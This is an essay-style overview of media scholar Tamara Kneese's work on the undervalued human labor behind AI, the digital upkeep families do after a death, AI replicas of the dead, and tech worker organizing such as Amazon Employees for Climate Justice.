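# Tamara Kneese on the hidden labor behind AI and on tech worker organizing

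## The argument that AI is built on undervalued labor

Artificial intelligence systems depend on people who collect and label data, review harmful material and correct the systems' mistakes. Tamara Kneese, a media scholar and labor organizer, is among the writers who argue that the industry undervalues and hides this work. It is often called hidden labor because a system's users, and often its builders, do not see it. Kneese uses the term broadly, to include both labeling images for a few cents each and care and maintenance, such as looking after a family or keeping old accounts and devices usable.

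Kneese came to the subject through universities and industry. She has a PhD from New York University and was an assistant professor of media studies at the University of San Francisco. At Intel she directed developer engagement for the green software team, which worked on the environmental cost of computing. According to Data & Society's profile *Tamara Kneese*, she was then lead researcher at the Green Software Foundation, an industry body, before joining Data & Society, a research institute, where she ran a lab on the effects of algorithms and later a program on climate, technology and justice. After that she was a senior research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and in September 2026 she began a one-year fellowship at the University of Virginia's Environmental Institute. Her books are *Death Glitch* (2023) and *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* (2025), the second written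 with the Capacitor Collective. She also organizes with the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of workers across the industry.

### How data work reaches an AI developer

Data work means producing, labeling, checking and rating the data and outputs that developers need to train and run AI systems. Content moderation means reviewing posts, images or model outputs and removing those that break the rules. The two overlap because developers can use moderators' decisions to train automated filters.

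The simplest arrangement is the crowdwork platform, where a company or university posts thousands of small tasks with a price on each and strangers complete them from home. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Miceli and Gebru, 2022) gives the example of ImageNet, a 2009 collection of labeled pictures that helped bring deep learning into the mainstream. Its makers got the labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A thousand people on such a platform can label a million images by doing a thousand each, and a single task might pay a few cents.

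Content moderation more often goes through an outsourcing company with its own offices and managers. Meta hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to moderate Facebook posts. Moderators in Kenya had 50 seconds to decide whether the violence in a video broke the rules, regardless of the video's length, and software tracked how long they took. Each decision also gave Meta a labeled example for its automated systems.

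Google buys ratings of its search results and chatbot answers from vendors such as GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and in turn gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. A search rater sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's need, giving Google a human judgment of which version works better.

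The newest kind of data work calls for professional skill. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to automation. A recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. After an AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model it was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". Two days after she started, the project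 stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

### The argument in Kneese's 2023 report

Kneese made her case about AI and labor in *Climate Justice & Labor Rights* (2023), which she wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social consequences of AI. The first of its two parts is largely about carbon accounting and corporate climate targets, and the labor argument turns up in short passages along the way. Kneese does not lay it out in steps. What follows is a reconstruction:

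- AI depends on human work along its whole supply chain. Kneese's examples are cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Foxconn factory workers in China, poorly paid annotators around the world, and people in India who handle electronic waste.
- Outsourcing and the appearance of automation hide that work.
- Workers who are hidden have less power over their pay and conditions.
- Companies can therefore build AI on labor that they undervalue, and any account of AI's costs that looks only at the model, or only at its emissions, will miss much of what it takes to produce.

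Kneese reports little of this as her own finding. She links to journal articles and press reports about the miners, factory workers and waste handlers, and to a magazine investigation about the annotators. Her account of how this labor is hidden draws on a paper by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that a convoluted supply chain weakens developers' sense of responsibility for what happens elsewhere in it. This is slightly different from not seeing the labor, since an engineer may know that annotators exist and still regard them as somebody else's responsibility. Kneese discusses her own time at Intel only in the second part, where it concerns company-approved employee groups, not data workers.

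The third premise is the least developed in Kneese's report, so the detail has to come from her sources. In her second part she cites Williams and colleagues, who have closer experience of the work. Williams drove deliveries for Amazon, and Miceli has worked with annotators in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. They also describe content moderation at length, which Kneese hardly mentions, although the psychological harm is plainest there. They say companies recruit refugees, prisoners and others with few job options, often through third parties, and that these workers cannot afford to lose the job by complaining. Poverty explains much of why these workers are in a weak position, and being hidden makes that position worse but may not have caused it.

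### How the premises hold up

Few people seriously dispute that AI has needed a great deal of human work, but estimates of how many people do it vary widely. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli put the number at about 160 million in 2021 and said it had grown since. A 2023 World Bank estimate ranges from above 100 million to over 400 million, though Casilli is "a bit suspicious" of it. Both figures include many kinds of online task work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity count only the people who train models for the companies that build them, and estimate "likely tens of thousands". The estimates differ mostly because they define the work differently, and the larger numbers are not counts of people training chatbots.

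There is good direct evidence that companies conceal human labor. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe workers in Madagascar who watched security footage day and night as the "algorithm" behind supposedly intelligent cameras. They also treat an investment firm's finding that 40 percent of 2,830 European AI start-ups showed no sign of using AI as a sign of how common concealed human labor is, but a company can exaggerate its technology without having people secretly do the work. Nondisclosure agreements are better evidence. Casilli says companies use them to protect unreleased products, to keep the workforce out of view, and because they worry that annotators who compare notes will bias the data. The agreements also stop workers from finding out that they share a situation, which Casilli considers part of the purpose.

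The best recent American evidence on pay and conditions is the study by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two organizations surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and workers' networks. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

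The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $435 a week, or $22,620 over 52 weeks. These totals are useful only as an illustration, because multiplying two medians does not give the median worker's income, and not everyone has 52 weeks of work. The low wage was also found mainly among part-time employees, who made up 45 percent of the sample and had a median of $14.60 an hour, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors.

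Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly wage further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, about a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, and one who waits eight earns $11.76. The minimum wage in Missouri, where one of the interviewed raters lives, was $13.75 at the time. Only 22 respondents had calculated their effective wage, and 73 percent of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

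A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance through their employer. Their answers about control bear more directly on Kneese's third premise. Only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and it is hard to bargain with an employer who won't explain the rules. Vendors had suspended 31 percent at some point, nearly always without pay, and some of those workers never learned why.

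This was a union's survey, distributed partly through workers' networks, and people with grievances had more reason to answer it. It also had no comparison group, such as call-center staff working from home. The survey therefore shows that these conditions exist at large vendors in the United States, but it doesn't show how typical they are. Many respondents also liked the work itself. They valued working at home and choosing their own hours, and 34 percent reported a disability.

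For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union to study the outsourcing companies. Union members helped write the questionnaire and sent it out through their contacts, and 81 people replied. Nearly all were content moderators, and 83 percent were out of work when they answered. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. Roughly seven in ten of those who named an employer had worked for Sama. The researchers do not claim that the sample is representative, and the survey covers a narrower area than "Africa" in the title suggests.

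Of the 58 people who answered the question on salary, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month, or about $1.40 to $2.85 an hour for 22 eight-hour days. The paper reports that 72.4 percent earned $500 or less, but this seems to leave out the lowest bracket. Including it gives 47 of 58, or 81 percent. Average earnings in Kenya are about $590 a month. Contracts were mostly short. About a quarter of the workers had one of less than three months, and seven people had none. Forty-four percent had agreed to work more than eight hours a day, but 61 percent said they did.

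Low pay was the most common complaint, raised by 89 percent of those surveyed, while 83 percent feared reprisals for speaking up and two-thirds mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. The union's members told the researchers that some workers who labeled data or moderated posts had contracts that called them customer service representatives, which hid the work they did. The paper's map of 17 companies is less reliable than its survey. It lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, a figure that is very unlikely to be correct.

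### Pay and workers' other options

One objection is that wages depend on what else a worker could be doing, so making data workers visible would not by itself raise their pay. Pay for expert work supports this objection. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Earlier that year, Fortune (2026) found advertisements on Mercor's site offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's managers also kept the client's name from Katya, who thought the pay was good. If concealment held wages down, it should hold down everyone's.

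The workers' remarks support this. "They know the job market sucks", one contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A scientist with a doctorate, who did the same tasks as people without one, thought companies were taking advantage of degrees with little value on the job market. Some respondents cannot take other jobs because of their health or family duties, so a vendor hardly needs secrecy to keep their pay low.

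Williams and Miceli reply to one version of the objection, the claim that $2 an hour is fair in Kenya, Syria or Venezuela because local wages are low. They say such pay barely covers survival and leaves nothing for planning ahead or for a child's education, and that wages should reflect the nature of the work and the value it creates. They note that contractors in the United States got $15 an hour for similar work on ChatGPT. But this reply is about what workers deserve, and someone could accept all of it and still think that workers' alternatives determine what they actually get. On that narrower point, Williams and Miceli more or less agree with the objection. "Visibility is certainly not enough", they write, and they also ask for enforceable labor standards and a say for workers in decisions.

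A better reply is that a worker's other options set only the least they will accept, and a rich client can usually afford more. Where pay falls between the two is a matter of bargaining, which depends partly on whether workers can share information and act together. In 2023, raters of Google's search results won their first raise, with the union's support. Those who had been making as little as $10 an hour went to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. The union credits organizing. Without a comparison group, nobody can rule out that a tight labor market contributed, but the raise suggests that $10 was not the most the job could pay.

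Visibility without that kind of backing can even harm workers. Pidoux and colleagues write that several spokespeople of the African Content Moderators Union have ended up on industry blacklists since going public, and that at least three have no stable job. So Kneese's third premise probably holds only in a weaker form. Secrecy makes it harder for workers to find out who the client is, what others earn and whom to bargain with, but it doesn't determine their wages.

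### Whether AI still needs human data workers

The other objection, to the first premise, is that the dependence on people may be temporary, because software can now generate training examples, label images and grade the answers of other models. Some data workers are already helping to end that dependence. An AI trainer in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating tasks that were themselves about rating AI tasks, and 36 percent of the survey's respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

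Routine labeling work is already well into decline. 母 (2026), in *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* ("In the AI era, data annotators who can 'only click a mouse' are no longer enough"), reported from Jiangsu province, China, in September that an image that once took an annotator five minutes now takes one. Software draws the boxes first, and the annotator only corrects them. The head of a data company in the city of Xuzhou estimated that automatic labeling can replace about 85 percent of the manual work in mature fields such as driver assistance and factory inspection. That is one executive's estimate, but a smaller firm nearby had shrunk from more than a hundred employees to just over twenty full-time staff within about a year, and its monthly revenue had fallen by about 90 percent.

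Spending on expert data work, by contrast, has risen. Fortune reported that Mercor was paying out about $2 million a day in January 2026. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November the company raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the year before. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in that being true, but the growth in payments is some evidence for his claim. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (2026) reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year to win customers there, including Chinese developers.

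The demand comes from how models learn by trial and error. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, so a model can practice programming against an automatic check. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to the 凤凰网 feature, developers have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work in their fields, which can take the place of the missing test. AI graders don't remove this need as long as people have to supply the standards they apply. It is unclear whether models will eventually write reliable criteria themselves, and this can't be determined from the spending figures.

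Greater demand has not made the work more secure. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more but whom the platforms treat as expendable. Mercor's own numbers may help explain why. Foody says the company has more than five million experts in its network, but it was paying about 30,000 in August, so fewer than one in a hundred may be working at any given time. Split among 30,000 people, $4 million a day is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average rate of $86 an hour that Mercor advertised in January.

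The new jobs are also mostly out of reach for the people Kneese wrote about in 2023. Monthly pay in the Chinese industry now ranges from 2,000 yuan for basic labeling to 50,000 for the most advanced work, and a manager in Nanjing said that jobs at the top of the market require at least a doctorate. Someone who has spent years drawing boxes around cars for a few hundredths of a yuan each can't easily move up to writing criteria for radiologists. The radiologists' work may not last either. In a passage highlighted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza expects that the number of people doing data work may keep rising while each particular job ends as soon as a machine can imitate it.

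## Care and maintenance work in digital systems

Relatives and ordinary users do most of the work that Kneese describes in *Death Glitch*. Unlike data workers, they aren't paid, and no company has contracted them to do it. Some of this work is care work, which means looking after people, paid or unpaid, and includes sustaining families and communities. The rest is maintenance work, which means keeping existing systems, accounts and devices usable.

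Kneese counts care and maintenance as labor because digital things don't last on their own. Somebody has to pay for the domain name, delete the spam and copy the files to a new drive before the old one fails. While the owner of an account is alive, these chores are small and scattered enough to go unnoticed. Kneese told Hannabach (2023), in *Tamara Kneese on Death in the Digital Platform Age*, that she draws on Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who argued that people mostly notice infrastructure when it breaks down. A user's death is this kind of breakdown because companies design their products for living customers. The death causes what Kneese calls a glitch, and someone has to take over the owner's chores.

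In the book's subtitle, Kneese blames techno-solutionism, the treatment of social or political problems as if a technical product could solve them. Digital estate-planning startups are a good example. They promise to organize people's accounts and pass them on when they die. A customer who signs up at 40 may need the company to last another 40 years, but in Cleveland Review of Books' *Coding the Dead*, Kneese says most of the startups she studied closed long before they could transfer anything between generations.

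### One blog after its author's death

*Tamara Kneese, Death Glitch* (Maddalena, 2024) describes one of the cases in Kneese's book, the blog of Derek K. Miller, a writer and editor near Vancouver who died of colorectal cancer in 2011. His widow, Airdrie, took over the blog's upkeep.

Miller had designed the site and maintained it himself for as long as he could. His page *About This Website and Me* shows what the companies provided. JaguarPC rented him server space, Flickr stored his photographs, and Blogger supplied the publishing software until May 2010, when he switched to Movable Type. By then he had known about the cancer for three years, and he had nearly ten years of posts to convert.

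In *The last post*, Miller (2011) explains that he wrote the message in advance and asked his family and friends to publish it after he died. He called this the first part of turning an active website into an archive. He died on May 3. The post went up the next day and drew so many readers that the site crashed, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Someone added a line about his death to the top of the page about the site, but further down, the page still describes him in the present tense as living in Burnaby with his wife and two daughters.

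The work after that is more routine. Kneese described it to the Taipei Times (2023), speaking of illness blogs in general rather than of the Millers. The survivor pays the domain and hosting fees, answers emails from new readers and keeps up relationships with people who followed the blog. Files need moving when a format goes out of date, a hard drive wears out or a cloud provider goes bankrupt. The family does this work and decides what to keep, using storage and software that it pays companies to provide.

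Some spouses began the work well before the blogger's death. Kneese told Hannabach about husbands and wives who copyedited and uploaded posts once the blogger was too ill to do it, and about some who posted the farewell before the blogger had died. The same people might also be doing the nursing and the housework. Kneese therefore treats digital upkeep as an extension of care and calls it "digital housekeeping", a term she borrows from feminist media theory.

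### Accounts that a platform controls

Miller had his own domain, and his family evidently had what they needed to log in. Most people leave accounts on large platforms, which their survivors don't control and may not be able to log in to. Kneese told the Taipei Times that a platform's contract is with one person and ends when that person dies, so relatives aren't legally supposed to use a password left to them. The password may also have changed, and using it on a financial account can set off a fraud alert. According to a summary of her 2015 dissertation, published by ACLS, an American federation of scholarly societies, the law did not recognize people's online traces as property or pass them down to kin.

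Facebook does more than most companies to maintain dead users' profiles. It has a memorial mode and lets users name a "legacy contact" to look after their profile. But users had to push the company to keep the profiles of people who had died. After the Virginia Tech shootings in 2007, Facebook said it would follow its normal practice and deactivate the victims' profiles after 30 days, and friends and relatives petitioned it to keep them. Families still face what Kneese calls "a sea of bureaucracy" to have a profile preserved or deleted. These unpaid relatives share the work of maintaining profiles with the paid but little-seen contract moderators who handle their requests. During the pandemic, Facebook warned that requests would take longer because it was short of staff and so many people had died.

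Devices can be harder to inherit than accounts. Kneese interviewed people who had taken over smart homes after the person who set them up had died or moved away. The original owner had presumably bought the devices to save effort, but an alarm system developed a strange bug, the lights fell out of sync, and the blinds were impossible to reprogram.

### AI replicas of the dead

An AI replica is a chatbot or synthetic voice that imitates a particular dead person. In the title of a 2023 *Wired* essay, Kneese warned that using generative AI to resurrect the dead "will create a burden for the living". She returned to the subject the following April in a talk, *Making Kin with Chatbots at the End of the World* (Kneese, 2024).

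Kneese's reasoning about replicas of the dead follows from the blogs. Someone has to gather the dead person's letters, messages and recordings and keep them readable. The replica then runs on software and servers that usually belong to a company, which can change the product, raise the price or shut down. If the company fails, the family may have to grieve a second time. Relatives have to deal with all of this, and Kneese points out that women and marginalized groups often do the work of maintaining automated systems. Data annotators and other paid workers also do some of the upkeep.

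Kneese's most telling example is the family of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. Kurzweil kept his father's letters, photographs and other papers in a storage unit for decades, and eventually used them to make a chatbot. His daughter Amy, a cartoonist, could talk to this chatbot version of her grandfather, who had died before she was born, but she was not allowed to keep a record of its answers. The family had archived the papers but did not control what the software produced from them. Airdrie Miller was in a better position, since a family that runs its own website can copy the files and move them to another host.

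Mourners may also supply a company with new data. In 2022 Amazon demonstrated a prototype of Alexa that read *The Wizard of Oz* to a child in his dead grandmother's voice. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, Kneese argues that Amazon's real goal was to collect data from people's homes. This is her inference about the company's motives. Amazon did, however, announce in September 2023 that it would use conversations with Alexa to train its language model, so a child talking to such a device would be doing a small amount of unpaid data work.

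Kneese's argument about control is stronger than her argument about burden. She doesn't measure how much work replicas make for families, and she mostly extrapolates from websites and smart homes. A replica sold by subscription might need less attention than a blog, because the company would handle the hosting and updates. Relatives would still have to pay the bill, risk losing the replica, and make the unpleasant decision of when to switch it off. Software could do some of the other chores, such as converting old files, but somebody would still have to pay for it and give it access.

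Replicas of the dead may also be worth some trouble. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) expect that within our lifetimes people may commonly create AI agents to interact with loved ones after their own deaths, and they consider both the benefits and risks. Morris works at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in such agents. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books that she was "somewhat sympathetic" to Kurzweil's wish to revive his father, and that the idea might comfort some people. Her doubts there were largely about consent and whether a relative, an executor or even an employer should have the right to make a replica. An employer making one is a serious possibility, since a studio could use a dead actor's likeness instead of hiring someone.

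Kneese has since become harsher. In an essay for Data & Society, written during the second Trump administration, she calls chatbot replacements for dead relatives "intimate horrors". The essay has no evidence about how mourners experience them, so it is hard to say whether the upkeep is a burden or something many families would gladly take on.

### Care in place of support

Kneese had already written about care more generally in 2020, when she and the scholar Hi'ilei Julia Hobart wrote the introduction to *Radical Care*, an issue of the journal *Social Text*. They define radical care as "a set of vital but underappreciated strategies for enduring precarious worlds". They mean care that people organize for themselves and each other without waiting for an institution to provide it, and they see political promise in it.

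They also warn that care is tied to inequality and that the powerful can use it for their own ends. If people will look after each other anyway, an institution can rely on their unpaid labor and withhold its own support. A contribution to the issue describes a milder version, in which universities offer meditation apps and yoga classes instead of more substantial help.

Delivery couriers who work through apps often get no life insurance from the company, and the job is dangerous, especially by bicycle. When a courier dies, friends and relatives may raise money for the family on GoFundMe. The donations cover a cost that an employer's death benefit might have covered, but they are an unreliable substitute. Kneese told Hannabach that in crowdfunding for funerals, the rich tend to get richer, while poor and disabled people don't get the help they need.

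Kneese doesn't think Facebook owes anyone a permanent memorial. She told the Taipei Times that companies shouldn't be responsible for people's entire digital afterlives, and that people shouldn't expect to pass on everything they accumulate. But she wants companies to put resources into planning for their users' deaths, probably under regulation that requires it. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Tamara Kneese about Death Glitch*, she says properly funded public archives would be more prudent than platforms or startups for long-term preservation.

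### Is all of this labor?

If answering a reader's email is labor, then sorting old photographs and wishing a friend a happy birthday on Facebook probably are too. We can't learn much about who is being exploited from a word that covers all of these as well as moderating violent videos for a living.

Reviewers of *Death Glitch* have touched on this problem without quite raising it. Maddalena admires the book but says that it uses terms such as "ritual", "ghosts" and "memorialization" without theorizing them, and never makes clear what death is. She doesn't include labor among these terms, and she credits much of the book's strength to its feminist and Marxist approach. Eden (2025), in *Book Review*, also liked the book but found its Marxist discourse a little heavy.

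Kneese cites the media scholar Shannon Mattern's caution against romanticizing repair, and asks who gets to enjoy maintenance as an adventure and for whom it is "a necessity and a drudgery". So she doesn't treat all effort as alike, and it matters whether a person could reasonably refuse it. She also says that letters and printed photographs need care, but not the perpetual upkeep that digital systems do. Some of that extra work exists because companies build products to be replaced.

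This suggests asking whether a company's choices created the work and whether the company gains from it. A relative struggling with Facebook's procedures can fairly complain that the company created the work, and probably that it gains from it too, because simpler procedures or more staff would cost money. A widow who writes back to her husband's readers has no such complaint. Her hosting company collects a fee, as the owner of a storage unit would, and gains nothing from her letters.

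Even Facebook's gain from memorials is uncertain. Kneese says memorials have commercial value because they bring friends and family back to the site, but that this value eventually runs out while the data still costs money to store. She told the Cleveland Review of Books that mourning "doesn't necessarily translate into the bottom line". If memorials lose money, it is hard to argue that the company profits from the mourners' work.

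The archive depends on the widow's work, but the industry doesn't, or at least not in the way it depends on data workers. Google needs its search raters, while JaguarPC would hardly be affected if Miller's site disappeared. Kneese's account of care shows that digital things need more human attention than their makers admit, but it is much weaker evidence that AI companies profit from labor they don't pay for.

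Some people want to tend the digital remains of the dead. Lapper (2024) cites Kneese's view that this is embodied labor alongside the philosopher Patrick Stokes's view that the living have a moral duty to the dead who persist online. Both can be right. Raising children is hard work, and most parents who say so are not asking for a wage. But a sense of duty also makes it difficult to stop, and in *Dead Links*, Bunk's excerpt from her essay, Kneese reports that what people want done after their deaths is often not what their mourners want to do. One widow may keep her husband's website running because she loves hearing from his readers, while another does the same work and pays the hosting bill only because he asked her to.

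## How tech workers organize

Someone who maintains a dead relative's website has no employer to bargain with, but drivers, data workers and engineers all depend on a company that decides what they earn. Kneese has organized with some of these workers through the Tech Workers Coalition since 2017. She, Enda Brophy, Julie Chen, Alessandro Delfanti, Brian Dolber and Lilly Irani explain the thinking behind this work in the title essay of the Capacitor Collective's *Notes Toward a Digital Workers’ Inquiry* (2025).

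The six scholars begin by criticizing their own profession for tending to portray digital workers as powerless and invisible. They write that some researchers "parachute into a labor community", publish what they learn behind a paywall and rarely go back. Part of this criticism could apply to the first half of Kneese's 2023 report, but Kneese writes in the second half that it is "just as important to look at how workers organize".

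Their alternative is digital workers' inquiry, research that workers in the digital economy do, or help to do, in order to organize. It can be as informal as a conversation. In the Tech Workers Coalition's early years, the icebreaker at monthly meetings was for members to tell each other what they did at work, how it made the company money and what frustrated them about it.

The idea comes from *operaismo*, or workerism, an Italian movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Its researchers, who hoped for a revolution, studied factory work and housework together with the people who did it. They distinguished the technical composition of the working class, which is how managers and machines organize the work, from its political composition, which is how workers organize themselves against their employers. The British journal *Notes from Below* later added social composition, which covers workers' lives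 beyond the job, including race, gender and disability.

At Google Books, for example, the contractors who scanned pages worked in a separate building from Google's other staff (technical composition), and most were women and people of color (social composition). Political composition concerns whether they had any organization in common with the engineers. An inquiry is supposed to help workers build that common organization. The Tech Workers Coalition itself began when a cafeteria worker who had become an organizer recruited an engineer to meetings in support of service workers who were unionizing.

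### What workers use research for

Workers may need research to find out who their colleagues are. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk rarely meet, so one of them, known as Clickhappier, compiled academic studies of the workforce and found that most of it was college educated. The Collective's project also helped the Alphabet Workers Union survey Alphabet's contractors through the company's internal messaging systems. The survey showed enormous pay differences between contractors and direct employees.

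Students and Mechanical Turk workers built Turkopticon in 2008. Workers use it to review employers who post tasks and to check other workers' reviews before accepting a job. The Capacitor Collective credits it with eventually pressuring Amazon into displaying the percentage of jobs each employer had paid for.

Another use is to understand the software that sets pay and assigns work. In 2021 Rideshare Drivers United, a California drivers' organization, studied pay with help from a cooperative whose app collects drivers' own data. PolicyLink, a research group, analyzed the results and estimated median take-home pay at $6.20 an hour.

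That number depends heavily on what counts as an hour and what counts as a cost. Suppose a driver is logged in for an hour, spends 40 minutes on trips and collects $20. She has earned $30 an hour if only the trips count, and $20 if the waiting counts too. If she drove 24 miles, the car cost her $13.44 at 56 cents a mile, the rate the US tax authority allowed in 2021, and she is left with $6.56. But that rate includes insurance and the car's loss of value, some of which she would have paid anyway. If she counts only fuel and wear, at perhaps 25 cents a mile, she keeps $14.

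Uber and Lyft prefer to calculate drivers' hourly pay without counting the time they spend waiting for rides. The companies helped pay for the campaign behind Proposition 22, the 2020 California measure that denies drivers full employment rights. It guarantees them 120 percent of the minimum wage plus a sum per mile, but only between accepting a ride and dropping off the passenger. It can be reasonable to exclude waiting time, since a driver may be waiting at home or have a rival's app open. But for someone who drives full time and bought the car to do it, the lower figure that counts waiting time is more accurate.

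The six scholars conclude that Proposition 22 lowered pay, but the $6.20 figure isn't enough to show that by itself, because the effect depends on what drivers would have earned without the measure. The drivers were taking part in an organizing campaign and may not have been typical. The same goes for a later study in Toronto, which estimated a median of C$6.37 from 96 weekly statements.

The researchers reject the idea of objective research and say that an inquiry is always on the side of labor, so they wouldn't regard taking sides as a flaw. But a pay estimate is only useful against a company if people who don't share the researchers' politics can check it. They can check the driver studies because those use payment data, which makes the studies more conventional than the theory behind them.

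Research can also show workers where they have leverage. During a 2021 strike across Amazon's operations in Italy, drivers in Milan alone stopped the delivery of tens of thousands of orders, and the strikers learned that delivery was the network's weak point. Workers in Canada have mapped Amazon's warehouses for similar reasons, but the mapping has not yet led to a strike or protest.

### Employee groups and the "sandbox"

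An engineer who objects to what an employer is building has other options, and the easiest is to join a company-approved group. Kneese examined where such efforts lead in *Turning the Tide* (December 2025), after 12 months of research alongside tech workers concerned about the climate. At the launch event, recorded in Data & Society's *Climate-Conscious Tech Workers* (2025), she said she had spoken to people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and smaller startups, and to many who had left the industry disillusioned. Interviews like these are more useful for understanding how such efforts fail than for estimating how often they fail.

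Kneese uses the term "lab mindset" for handling environmental problems inside companies through measurement, efficiency and innovation. She contrasts it with the organizer mindset, which means using insider knowledge and collective pressure to change who makes decisions. She understands the appeal of the lab mindset, since managers want numbers and performance reviews reward them. But an engineer who measures a model's emissions may still have no power to stop its launch.

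Eliza Pan, who co-founded Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and worked at the company for six years, first tried the lab approach. She wanted her part of Amazon to include carbon in its regular reports. Her colleagues weren't hostile, but they had no time and the company measured them on other things. She also met with other employees who wanted to make climate part of their jobs. By her account, Amazon turned that group into an official "sustainability ambassadors" program, which taught teams to sort their trash and use mugs instead of disposable cups. Pan concluded that employees had a "sandbox" in which they could work as hard as they liked, as long as they didn't interfere with the company's priorities.

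Employee resource groups, which companies approve and volunteers run, have the same weakness. Kneese belonged to one for LGBTQIA employees at Intel and found it useful for learning about the company's healthcare benefits. But these groups often lack money and an executive's support, and the extra work tends to fall on people who already have a harder time at the company. A former Airbnb employee she cites found that his group relied on unpaid labor, especially from Black women. The group gave employees a place to talk about inequality, but management could still lay them off.

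Mozilla employees pressed the company into making four climate commitments, Frenzel, Kneese and Peters write in *Labor*. Microsoft's sustainability network grew to more than 10,000 members. Its leaders urged the company to reconsider letting oil and gas companies use its AI for new exploration, but Microsoft didn't adopt their suggestions, Trellis reports. Two of the leaders, Holly and Will Alpine, left and started a campaign against such contracts.

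### Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

Pan and her colleagues began organizing in 2018, with months of conversations over coffee. The next year, more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, demanding that the company cut its emissions and stop helping oil companies find new deposits, according to Fortune (2020). They followed it with a walkout in September 2019. The day before the walkout, Amazon announced its Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. Pan counts this as a victory for the organizers. The timing supports her view, although Kneese recalls that companies were already competing then to have the best-sounding climate commitment.

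Amazon was less tolerant of public criticism. In January 2020, more than 300 employees published statements under their own names, defying a policy that they said put their jobs at risk. The company told Fortune that employees could work with its internal sustainability teams but could not "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company", limits similar to the sandbox Pan describes.

In April Amazon fired two of the group's founders, the designers Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had been speaking up for warehouse workers during the pandemic. Amazon's stated reason was "repeatedly violating internal policies", Meyersohn reports in *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired*. A union local filed a charge for them with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law. A year later the agency found that the firings were illegal,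 Day (2021) reported in *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*. The agency said it would bring a case unless Amazon settled.

Amazon settled in September 2021. The two women said Amazon would have to pay their lost wages and post a notice to tech and warehouse workers nationwide, according to Carrier Management (2021). By settling, Amazon avoided a trial that NECN notes could have ended in an order to rehire them.

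Amazon had threatened the two women with dismissal over their climate activism, but it fired them only after they organized in support of low-wage workers. Kneese takes this order of events from Williams and colleagues and concludes that companies can tolerate climate campaigns, which may please customers, but that solidarity across the workforce threatens their profits. This is plausible, but Amazon might have fired them at the same point if it was counting violations. The agency's finding weakens Amazon's explanation but doesn't prove Kneese's.

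The group's latest letter, from November 2025, is about AI. Its signers asked Amazon to power all its data centers with local renewable energy, give non-managers a say in how it uses AI, and pledge that its AI won't be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. More than 1,000 of Amazon's approximately 1.53 million employees signed, according to Paoli (2025) in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false".

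That is about an eighth of the signatures on the 2019 letter, and the group published only job titles this time. Fear of layoffs is one likely reason. Another, according to Pan, is that Amazon has made it harder to organize by requiring moderators on internal email lists and training them to flag anything that looks like organizing. Organizers have turned to flyers, stickers and social media.

By November 2026, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter* had gathered more than 4,000 signatures from outside the company. It had done less to change Amazon's policy, and the group was still pressing its demands.

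### Help from outside the company

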